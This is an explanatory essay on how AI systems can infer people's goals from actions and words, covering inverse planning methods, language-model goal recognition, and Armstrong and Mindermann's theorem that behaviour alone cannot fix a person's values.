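In the noisily rational model, a person's actions vary at random around a good plan, but real people often start acting before they have worked out the whole plan. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, give the example of an agent in a maze that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. Each key works only once. The agent needs to collect two keys from the bottom of the maze first, but it uses the key it already has on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and gets stuck.

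Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) assumes that people look ahead only a limited distance, carry out the resulting partial plan, and plan again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, the observer extends these plans and gives more weight to guesses that predicted what happened. It can drop unlikely guesses and bring back a discarded goal if later actions support it.

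In the blue gem example, SIPS initially could not determine which of three gems the agent wanted. It ruled out the red gem when the agent walked past the door leading to it, and inferred that the goal was the blue gem when the agent wasted its key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that an assistant with this ability would not mistake someone's failure to reach a goal for evidence that they never wanted it.

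They compared SIPS with a standard method that computes a noisily rational policy for every possible goal. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when given a quarter and three quarters of the actions.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS, a quarter | SIPS, three quarters | Standard, a quarter | Standard, three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to a destination | 3 | 53% | 67% | 33% | 92% |
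| Maze with doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 74% | 33% | 33% |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 78% | 91% | 42% | 56% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 65% | 87% | 5% | 5% |

Much of the difference comes from how much computation each method needs. The standard method has to solve the whole problem for every goal before it can interpret any actions, and in the larger tasks the researchers stopped it before it had found usable policies. SIPS plans only as far as the observed actions require. In the maze it took an average of 0.9 seconds per action, compared with 154 seconds for the standard method.

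When the researchers gave the standard method the test paths in advance, so that it could focus on the relevant states, it beat SIPS on all four tasks at the three-quarter mark. No assistant could have that information in practice, but the result shows that much of the standard method's poor performance came from incomplete calculations.

However, SIPS's inferences from mistakes were closer to people's. In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths through the maze, its answers correlated with human judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method with advance information. The standard method treats turning back as another random slip, whereas people see it as a sign that the agent has noticed a problem with its plan.

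Most of the test paths in the table came from perfect planners or the kind of planner that SIPS assumes, which made the task easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried SIPS on paths from five human volunteers. After three quarters of the actions, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks. Guessing would have been right 33 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively.

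### Adding what people say

People also say what they want, and inverse planning can treat their words as further evidence. If a person's words and actions both follow from their goal, the update becomes:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

Suppose the woman calls the robot as she walks north and says, "Could you bring my card?" If people say this on 20 per cent of trips to libraries and 2 per cent of trips to cafés, the probability that she is going to the library rises from 0.12 to 0.58. The robot can also infer that she probably means her library card.

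Estimating the probability of a sentence is the hard part, because people can phrase a request in countless ways. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 for this step in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. They assumed that a person and a robot assistant share a plan, and that the person mentions the important things the robot should do. For each possible goal, a planning program worked out these actions and wrote them as a formal command. GPT-3 only had to estimate how likely someone would be to express that command in the words the person had used.

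Ying and colleagues tested this on 20 scenes in which a human and a robot worked together to reach one of four gems. The method's answers correlated at 0.96 with those of people who watched the same scenes. Both the method and the people identified the goal faster and with more certainty when they had the instruction as well as the actions.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, turned this observer into an assistant, CLIPS, that chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, weighting each possible goal by its probability. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS picks the door that leads to both of the gems she might want, so it can help without knowing which.

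An assistant can also mistake its own inactivity for evidence about a person's goal. The person's plan includes actions for the assistant, so if the assistant has stood still so far, it might conclude that she has a goal she doesn't need help with. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on her actions and words.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze, with four possible gems, and 25 in a simulated home, with six to twelve possible tasks. Many instructions were deliberately ambiguous. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", so the assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. For comparison, 100 people judged the maze problems, and GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, received the rules and the final picture. In the table, "correct help" means the share of chosen actions that were among the best ways to help.

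| Method | Maze: probability given to true goal | Maze: correct help | Home: probability given to true goal | Home: correct help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |

Even a perfect method could not reach a probability of 1, because some problems do not contain enough information to identify the goal. CLIPS could still help in most of these cases, since different goals often call for the same next step.

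The results with actions alone are low partly because of how the researchers designed the problems. In the maze, the actions-only result of 0.31 is only slightly better than the 0.25 an observer would get by treating all four gems as equally likely. The comparison therefore shows that combining words and actions helps when each is ambiguous, but it does not measure how informative actions are in everyday life.

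### Learning to infer intentions

SIPS and CLIPS need a programmer to supply a planner and a formal description of the world. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) contrasts such methods with neural networks that learn to infer mental states from examples of behaviour, and with more recent uses of language models. Wan and colleagues, whose robot had to work out what "that" on the sofa meant, trained neural networks on such examples in a method called FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning).

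FISER infers what the person means before choosing the robot's actions. The first part of a small network predicts the robot's task from the state of the room, the person's past actions and her request. The second part chooses commands to accomplish that task. In another version, the network first predicts the person's subgoal, such as getting all the books into a box, and then uses that subgoal to infer the robot's task.

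Wan and colleagues tested FISER on HandMeThat, a set of simulated household problems with four levels of difficulty. At level 1, the request is clear. At level 2, the person's past actions show what she means. At level 3, the robot must also consider her choice of words. For example, if there are books all over the room but only one coat, which is on the sofa, a person who wanted the coat would not need to add "from the sofa", so those words suggest she wants something else. Level 4 requests remain ambiguous even with all this information, so the robot can only guess from what people usually want.

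| Level | Network with no separate inference | FISER: infer task | FISER: infer subgoal, then task | GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to infer task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 89% | 72% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 55% | 74% | 74% | 36% | 80% |
| 3 | 36% | 52% | 52% | 18% | 40% |
| 4 | 38% | 43% | 51% | 17% | 30% |

Inferring the task first was most helpful at level 2, where the success rate rose by 19 percentage points. It also helped GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 25 per cent of level 2 problems with detailed instructions alone and 36 per cent when the researchers also prompted it to identify the task. Predicting the subgoal made the small network worse at level 1, where it didn't need that information, but better at level 4.

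Part of the improvement came from training FISER's two parts separately, whereas the ordinary network learned everything at once. When Wan and colleagues trained FISER all at once too, it still scored 74 per cent at level 2, but its score at level 1, also 74 per cent, was slightly below the ordinary network's.

FISER beat people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had trained on the same kind of problem and had learned what the simulated people usually want. The human participants had to rely on their general knowledge of households. A robot in a real home would lack FISER's advantage unless it had learned the habits of the people who live there.

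### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can also infer a goal without a separate planner or special training. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the rules of a task, the starting position, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, but no worked examples (hence "zero-shot"). The tasks included stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck, with an average of about 14 possible goals. The models had to score each goal and then name the highest-scoring goal or goals.

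The researchers compared the models with a program based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. For example, every plan for making tea must include heating water. The program scores each goal by the share of that goal's landmarks it has observed so far.

Accuracy in this test is the share of problems in which the method's answer included the true goal. A method could score 100 per cent by naming every goal on the list, so the researchers also measured precision, which gives less credit for longer answers. A correct answer that names four goals counts as a quarter.

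| Method | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with 50% | Accuracy with 100% | Precision with 10% | Precision with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 3% | 24% |

GPT-OSS-20B looks better than the landmark program when there is little evidence, but at that stage it named nearly five goals per problem on average, compared with just over one for the landmark program. Given all the actions, it did about as well as the landmark program. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed as it saw more actions. Qwen often returned empty or unusable answers, so its low scores partly reflect trouble with the answer format.

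Gusmão and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly in how well they combine new evidence, and that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge of which goals are likely. The setup may account for part of the difference, because the prompt required scores before an explanation, which could disadvantage a model that reasons only in its visible answer. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o, so it probably did much more reasoning before it gave any scores. The researchers did not test whether the other models would improve if they could reason first.

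The models were also not told that some actions might be missing from the record, which led some of them to treat the remaining actions as an impossible sequence. But the models still made errors when they saw every action. In the task with the longest plans, which averaged 52 actions, GPT-5.4 identified the true goal from the full record in only 54 per cent of problems, compared with 93 per cent for the landmark program.

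A language model can also act as the planner in inverse planning. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, had a person and a robot build a structure out of coloured pieces. Each could see only their own picture of how the finished structure should look from their side. For each of four pictures the person might have, GPT-5.4 nano predicted what the person would do and compared this with what they had done. The results served as P(action | goal) in Bayes' rule.

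Five graduate students tried the system. The probability it gave to the correct picture started at 0.25 and rose, on average, with each of its two updates. The teams finished in an average of 5.2 steps, compared with 6.4 when the robot did not infer the person's goal. With only five participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. A practical advantage of the approach is that it doesn't require a program to compute the best plan for every goal.

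It also keeps the inferred goal separate from the rest of the system, so a programmer can inspect it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* points out that an ordinary language model may predict where someone is going without providing an internal record of the person's beliefs and desires that a programmer could edit to see how the prediction changes.

### A fixed list and a competent planner

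In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the goals could be. Baker and colleagues used three marked places, the CLIPS maze had four gems, and Gusmão and colleagues gave their models a written list that included the right answer. FISER has no explicit list, but it has to predict each subgoal by filling in a template with four slots, for example with "all", "book", "inside" and "box".

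This is a problem if the true goal is missing from the robot's list. Suppose the woman at the junction is going to a post office that is as far away as the café by each route. A robot that lists only the café and the library still gives the café a probability of 0.88. Her action doesn't reveal the mistake, because a person who wanted the café would also go north. If the robot added the post office, it would give the café and the post office 0.47 each, which would show that it needed more evidence.

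Some newer work tries to infer goals without such a list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines a person's actions with their stated preferences and lets the robot ask questions. *Act2Intention* (2026) sets the task of describing a phone user's intentions in words from a record of their actions on the screen.

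The experiments also assume that people plan reasonably well. Baker and colleagues' model assumes that the person can see the whole maze and takes a fairly efficient route, so it leaves out people who act on false beliefs. SIPS allows for short-sighted plans and dead ends but still assumes that the person is searching for a way to reach the goal. Gusmão and colleagues' records all came from plans for one of the listed goals.

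If the woman at the junction instead usually took the worse route, the calculation would reverse, and her step north would imply a probability of 0.88 that her goal is the library. The robot cannot tell from that step which kind of planner she is, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it could not tell by watching her for longer either.

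## Why behaviour and a perfect world model do not settle the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows everything it could learn by watching the woman at the junction. It has a perfect model of her environment and knows her whole policy, π̇, including what she would do in states she will never reach. Speaking is an action too, so the robot also knows how she would answer any question. Neither more observation nor a better world model could improve its predictions.

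The robot still has to split her policy into two parts it cannot observe: her reward function R and her planner p, which includes her biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if p(R) = π̇, meaning a person with that planner and reward function would do exactly what she does.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose the woman can go north or south, and she always goes north. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

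| Planner | Reward for north | Reward for south | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Goes north | Taking her north |
| Perverse: picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Goes north | Taking her south |
| Indifferent: goes north whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Goes north | Nothing, since she has no preference |

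The same method works for any policy, however complicated. The greedy version gives a reward of 1 to whatever action she would take in each state and 0 to every other action. The perverse version negates those rewards and has the planner pick the action with the lowest reward.

The indifferent planner ignores rewards, so it is compatible with every reward function, including one that gives 1 for standing on one leg. Armstrong and Mindermann use this planner to prove their first theorem, that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The woman's behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could not produce her policy from any reward function, such as one that always goes south.

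The noisily rational model used in inverse planning avoids the problem only because researchers assume that β is positive. With a β of −1, her step north towards the café would be just as probable if she wanted to be as far from it as possible but tended to choose actions that brought her closer.

More generally, a robot that applies Bayes' rule to a policy needs to calculate

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

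where P(p) is the probability it gives to each planner before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the left-hand side is undefined without P(p). They see this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves a person's preferences unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another ambiguity, which remains even when the observer knows the planner. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if they differ only by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ assigns any number to each state, γ discounts future rewards and E is the expected value over the next state. Along any path these adjustments cancel out, apart from the one for the starting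 state, so they never change which policy is best. An observer could tell such reward functions apart by watching a perfect planner in every possible kind of environment, but not if the planner is unknown.

### The cost of a wrong guess

A helper's regret is the value it loses by following its own policy when a different one would have been best:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy could expect. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017, which holds for every policy π:

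max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

The right-hand side is half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. So whatever the helper does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half that maximum.

Reversing a reward function swaps its best and worst policies. Let D be the gap in value between these two policies under the reward function where that gap is widest. The helper's regret under this function is how far its policy's value falls below the best policy's, and its regret under the reversed function is how far that same value is above the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

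At the junction, suppose the woman's preferred direction is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, so D is 2. A helper that takes her north has a regret of 0 if she wants to go north and 2 if she wants to go south. A helper that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever way she wants to go, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

The bound applies because her behaviour is compatible with both a reward function and its reverse. An assumption that excluded one of them could allow a helper to do much better, so the bound doesn't predict that a helper will do this badly. A reviewer of an early draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound, and considered the argument about simplicity the main new contribution.

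### Why simplicity does not help

Similar "no free lunch" theorems apply to all machine learning, and they are usually harmless. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but an algorithm biased towards simple rules will predict 10. The same preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, might favour "she wants to reach the café" over "she hates the café and is bad at avoiding it".

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of something by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is a million bits long and a short extra instruction takes 100 bits.

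Adding the instruction "apply this planner to this reward function" turns any compatible pair into a program for her policy. A compatible pair therefore needs at least 999,900 bits, because a smaller pair would give a program shorter than the shortest one for that policy. But a programmer can also start from the policy and add an instruction such as "do this, whatever the rewards are", which produces the indifferent pair in about 1,000,100 bits, within 200 bits of the minimum. The greedy and perverse pairs also need only a few short instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann call all three "degenerate" because they put all the information about her behaviour into either the planner or the reward function.

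Simplicity also fails to separate a realistic pair from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two reversals cancel. If a realistic account of the woman's wants and biases fits her policy, then an account in which she wants the exact opposite and her planner is reversed also fits, and it is only two minus signs longer.

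Even a few extra bits can matter, however. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each additional bit, so ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less likely. The reviewer complained that Armstrong and Mindermann had put no upper limit on the constants in their argument, but still expected the central claim to hold. Notation also makes it harder to identify the right pair from these few bits. "Pick the lowest" is as short as "pick the highest", and a programmer can write the same goal as a reward for being near the café or a penalty for being far from it. An arbitrary choice of notation can therefore determine which account needs the extra minus signs.

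Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs could count against a greedy planner, which may have to run the whole policy once for every available action. But the indifferent planner runs it only once, and a programmer can speed up the greedy planner with a shortcut. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a new degenerate pair could meet this requirement by using the indifferent construction in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest.

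The steps of the argument are not equally secure.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| Every policy risks at least half the worst-case regret | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short |
| A pair and its opposite are about equally simple | Proved for the same languages |
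| A realistic pair is well above the minimum complexity | Conjecture with informal support |

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic pair is the single character "0" and every alternative is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. The designer would also have to know the right pair already, so choosing the simplest pair in that language would not help anyone find it.

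The conjecture rests on how much detail a realistic account of human bias would need. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that splitting a policy into wants and mistakes adds information about whoever does the splitting. Even if the conjecture were false and the realistic pair were as simple as any other, Occam's razor could not single it out, because its opposite would be about as simple.

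### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns what a person does, so knowing how their brain produces that behaviour might reveal their goal. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early version of the argument, Armstrong considers an agent whose whole program is known. The agent presses button 0 until an outsider presses button X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on.

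An observer who has read every line of this agent's program still has to choose between three interpretations. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X releases it from an annoying obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing.

One of the two more realistic cases in the appendices to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. An observer who could inspect her program might be able to tell which, if it contained a variable named "probability of winning" that was calculated from the cards. But the observer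 would need to know that the variable meant what its name suggests. The states of a human brain don't come with names, so the symbol grounding problem applies to the person as well as the robot.

In the other case, a system shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like what they bought. One account is that they still act rationally and now want the products. Another is that their wants have not changed and the adverts have overridden their judgement. Both accounts predict the same purchases, but only the second gives the system a reason to stop showing the adverts.

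### What people add

People routinely infer one another's goals without needing proof, for example, that the woman at the junction isn't fleeing the café. Chai and Railton accept that behaviour leaves beliefs and preferences "greatly underdetermined", but note that the same is true when people interpret each other. People still communicate, make agreements and form long relationships, so underdetermination may not prevent AI systems from understanding people well enough for similar purposes.

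Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often succeed at inferring each other's goals, and they attribute this to shared assumptions. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about each other's goals must be relying on something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call the shared assumptions "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what counts as a person's goal or mistake. Two examples are "people usually prefer less pain" and "people who repeatedly lose their keys do not want to lose them".

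Human success is therefore good evidence that adequate assumptions exist, but it doesn't show that an AI system has them. Chai and Railton make a similar reservation, pointing out that people can draw on similar bodies and development when they interpret each other. They consider the risk of misunderstanding between people and AI systems much greater.

Armstrong attributes the shared assumptions to a mental faculty for understanding others, which evolution has made much the same in everyone. In *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*, he notes that the same faculty leads people to see motives in the wind and the stock market, which he takes as a sign that it is a product of human history, not pure logic. In *Dehumanisation errors*, he treats this roughly universal way of interpreting people as the standard for getting someone's goals right, with some uncertainty where interpretations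 differ. On this view, a helper needs to reproduce human judgement about goals, and knowing more physics would not help it do so.

### Learning "wanting" from examples

A commenter called steve2152 disputed the need for a special faculty. People learn the word "doorknob" by hearing it in a few clear cases and working out what those cases have in common. A new factory worker can learn what "flooping" means for a machine in the same way, by noticing the noise, loose belt and displaced gear that usually accompany the word. Perhaps an AI system, or even an alien, could learn "wants to take a walk", then "wants to be accepted", and eventually "wants", from enough labelled examples. Some cases would be borderline, as they are for people.

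Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that observers put on agents. But a system can learn to reproduce an interpretation from examples if people apply it consistently. A better answer is that the labels are themselves normative assumptions. Someone who labels a detour a "mistake" and a destination a "goal" is adding information that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The proposal is therefore consistent with the theorem, as steve2152 also thought.

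Success then depends on how many labels a system needs and how well it generalises from them. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic possibility in which a few labelled examples give the system a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then learn more from psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia. Without that rough idea, all this writing is just more behaviour to predict. For instance, one of the simplest explanations of a politician's speech is that the politician is perfectly rational and produces whatever words serve their purpose. Under that explanation, the speech need not contain any true information about what people want.

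In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He argues that anchoring, such as paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number, is formally very close to a matter of taste, such as paying more for chocolate in a nicer wrapper. Yet anchoring has little in common with other biases such as hindsight bias. A system might therefore learn a category that matched "preference" on all the labelled cases but mixed preferences with biases elsewhere. More intelligence would not correct this, because the system would be applying its category correctly. Neither scenario follows from the theorem, so experiments have to decide between them.

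### Assumptions from language models

Language models are trained on much of the writing Armstrong had in mind, including many explanations of why people do things. Suppose a man who has given up smoking takes a longer route home to avoid a tobacconist. A planner that models only the streets would treat the detour as an error, but a language model could recognise it as a way to avoid temptation. When Mangalindan and colleagues had a language model predict what a person would do under each possible goal, the model supplied an assumption about how people plan that no programmer had written down.

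Language models carry a good deal of information about what people typically choose. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and pick the life they would prefer from each pair. The stories differed in such things as income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This is strong evidence that the model can predict choices, but the theorem already assumes that the observer predicts choices perfectly. The study leaves open whether the model can identify which of those choices are mistakes.

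*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tested whether a language model could learn one decision maker's preferences from past choices and then make suitable recommendations for new ones. The model was reliable for some kinds of preferences and persistently failed for others. The test used an economic theory in which people are averse to disappointment, and it counted a recommendation as good if it respected that aversion. A different adviser might regard the aversion as a bias and recommend the opposite, so the researchers had to decide whether to respect it before they could score any answers.

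A language model can thus make the problem much easier in practice by supplying assumptions that many people share. But its training text also contains the disagreements about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, so its developers or users still have to make some choices.

### Inferring values from other values

People never get the chance to demonstrate most of what they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in your bedroom. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that this person shares the preference, because a scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. He argues that values have a rational structure, which an AI system could use to infer some values from others.

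He proposes that the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value of x and its alternative if o happens, minus their expected value if o does not happen. Suppose Miriam gives catching flu a value of −10 and avoiding it a value of 0. She believes she has a 10 per cent chance of catching it with a vaccination and a 30 per cent chance without. The impact of the vaccination is therefore −1 − (−3) = 2, so she values it even if it has no other benefit for her. Conversely, if she gets vaccinated, we can infer that she probably wants to avoid flu.

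This addresses the problem of extending known values to new situations, which Armstrong and Mindermann set aside, but it doesn't provide the first known value. If catching flu were worth +10 to Miriam, the vaccination would have an impact of −2, and a perverse planner would choose it for that reason. Her behaviour would be the same even though every value in the network had changed sign.

But the rational structure does let an observer infer more from each assumption. If it assumes that Miriam wants to be healthy and plans fairly well, it can infer her attitude to vaccines, scorpions and disasters that have never happened. An ordinary reward function can record that she values both vaccination and health, but not that she values vaccination for the sake of her health.

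### Comparing actions with approval

In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggested learning from both what people do and what they approve of. Someone may approve of saving money and still spend it, since people tend to favour the present more in their actions than in their stated preferences. Martin assumes that the same preferences underlie actions and approval, so any difference must come from bias. A system that compared the two could identify biases with fewer labelled examples.

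A system that compared people's actions with the approval they express would learn about biases that affect the two differently. It would miss biases that affect both equally, and the comparison would not show which to trust when they disagree. Someone who approves of saving but spends may be giving in to temptation, or may approve of saving only because it sounds responsible. Formally, expressing approval is also an action in the person's policy, so the theorem covers it too. Martin accepts that the method would still need some explicit information about what counts as a bias, and suggests measuring how much.

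*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of such a disagreement. It compared the preferences that language models expressed in answer to questions with their choices in games about money. It used only the final round of each game, when no later rounds could give a player a strategic reason to cooperate. In every game, all the models took more money for themselves than their answers implied. The models may have been selfish but answered politely, or generous but played badly, and the gap alone does not show which.

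Treating approval as evidence is also a choice about what role approval should play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements developers use to train language models. They may be extending the developers' own judgement, providing evidence about some independent fact, or exercising authority over how the system should behave. Martin's proposal treats approval as evidence, which can be wrong. If approval has authority instead, a system is not entitled to correct it for bias.

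### Putting a limit on people's mistakes

Another approach is to assume a limit on how far people's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keep every reward function consistent with that limit. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this with several imperfect demonstrators. They assume a separate limit, ε, for each demonstrator and keep only the reward functions under which all of them stay within their limits.

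At the junction, let the reward for north be x and the reward for south be 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. Always going north falls short of the best policy by 1 − 2x if x is below 0.5, and by nothing otherwise. A declared limit of 0 on this shortfall leaves every x from 0.5 upwards possible, and a limit of 0.2 leaves every x from 0.4 upwards. A limit of 1 leaves every value of x possible, which is consistent with the theorem. A strict limit therefore rules out a strong preference for south, but even a limit of 0 allows x to be 0.5, which would mean that the woman has no preference.

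To deal with such uninformative rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known or assumed to be much worse. This adds another assumption about what good behaviour looks like.

Adding demonstrators can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can come close to the one an ideal demonstrator would give, even if no actual demonstrator is nearly ideal. This requires that the demonstrators together cover enough different situations and that the declared limits are accurate and fairly tight.

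They tested the method in a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the recovered reward function, where 0 is a perfect result. The gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method based on noisy rationality, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

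In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The resulting model preferred the best answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75 per cent when trained on all five. The standard method averaged 32 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent it would have scored by rating all answers equally.

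These results show that an observer can learn a lot from people who are imperfect in different ways, but the observer has to know roughly how imperfect they are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits on this imperfection may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance. That works if someone can recognise good performance. For the woman at the junction, setting a limit means stating how far her behaviour falls short of what she wants, which is a normative assumption expressed as a number.

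*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also shows how much an observer's inferences depend on such assumptions. The paper considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that her average performance will approach the best possible, it can generally infer only her preferred action in each state, not how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she is noisily rational, it can estimate her whole reward function with a known margin of error. But this assumption is unrealistic, because she would need to know the exact value of every action to make errors in the right proportions.

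### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong wrote *Learning human preferences* partly because readers kept misunderstanding the theorem. He thinks it is relevant but does not justify radical scepticism. The theorem shows that no method can infer a person's goal from only their behaviour, a world model and a general preference for simplicity, even with more data, computing power or intelligence. But it does not show how strong the additional assumptions must be, and a few weak ones might be enough.

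It also does not limit prediction, because a system that only has to forecast or imitate what the woman does can ignore the difference between her goals and her mistakes. A helper that tries to do better than she would on her own needs to know the difference, so that it can correct her mistakes without changing her goals.

Assuming that people are competent works well in many areas. Economists and machine-learning researchers both infer preferences by assuming that people act rationally on their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a model, trained on 110 million Google Maps trips, that inferred how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Some of those travellers must have taken wrong turns, but most people choose reasonable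 routes most of the time. The same assumption does harm where people regularly act against their own wishes. If someone means to go to bed at eleven but stays up until two every night, a helper that made this assumption would conclude that they want less sleep.

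## When people act on mistaken beliefs

Some behaviour that looks like bad planning is good planning based on a false belief. A driver who skids on ice may have braked at the right moment for a dry road. To infer a goal from such behaviour, an agent needs two world models: its own, which predicts what each action will actually do, and a model of the person's beliefs, which predicts what the person expects each action to do.

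### Two maps of one junction

In the earlier junction example, a woman went north, and a robot with an accurate map gave the café a probability of 0.88 and the library 0.12. Suppose she wrongly believes that the eastern road to the library is closed, so going east would mean a detour.

| Direction she takes | Steps then left to the café | Steps then left to the library | Steps to the library, as she believes |
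|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| East | 4 | 4 | 8 |

On her map, north is two steps better than east for both goals. If she is noisily rational, she goes north with probability 0.88 whether she wants coffee or a book, so her step doesn't help distinguish the two goals. With equal priors, the probability that her goal is the café falls from 0.88 to 0.5.

A robot that ignores her false belief keeps its confidence in the café at 0.88. A more accurate street map would not help, because the robot's map is already correct. More observation could make the error worse, since a second step based on the same belief could raise the robot's confidence to 0.98.

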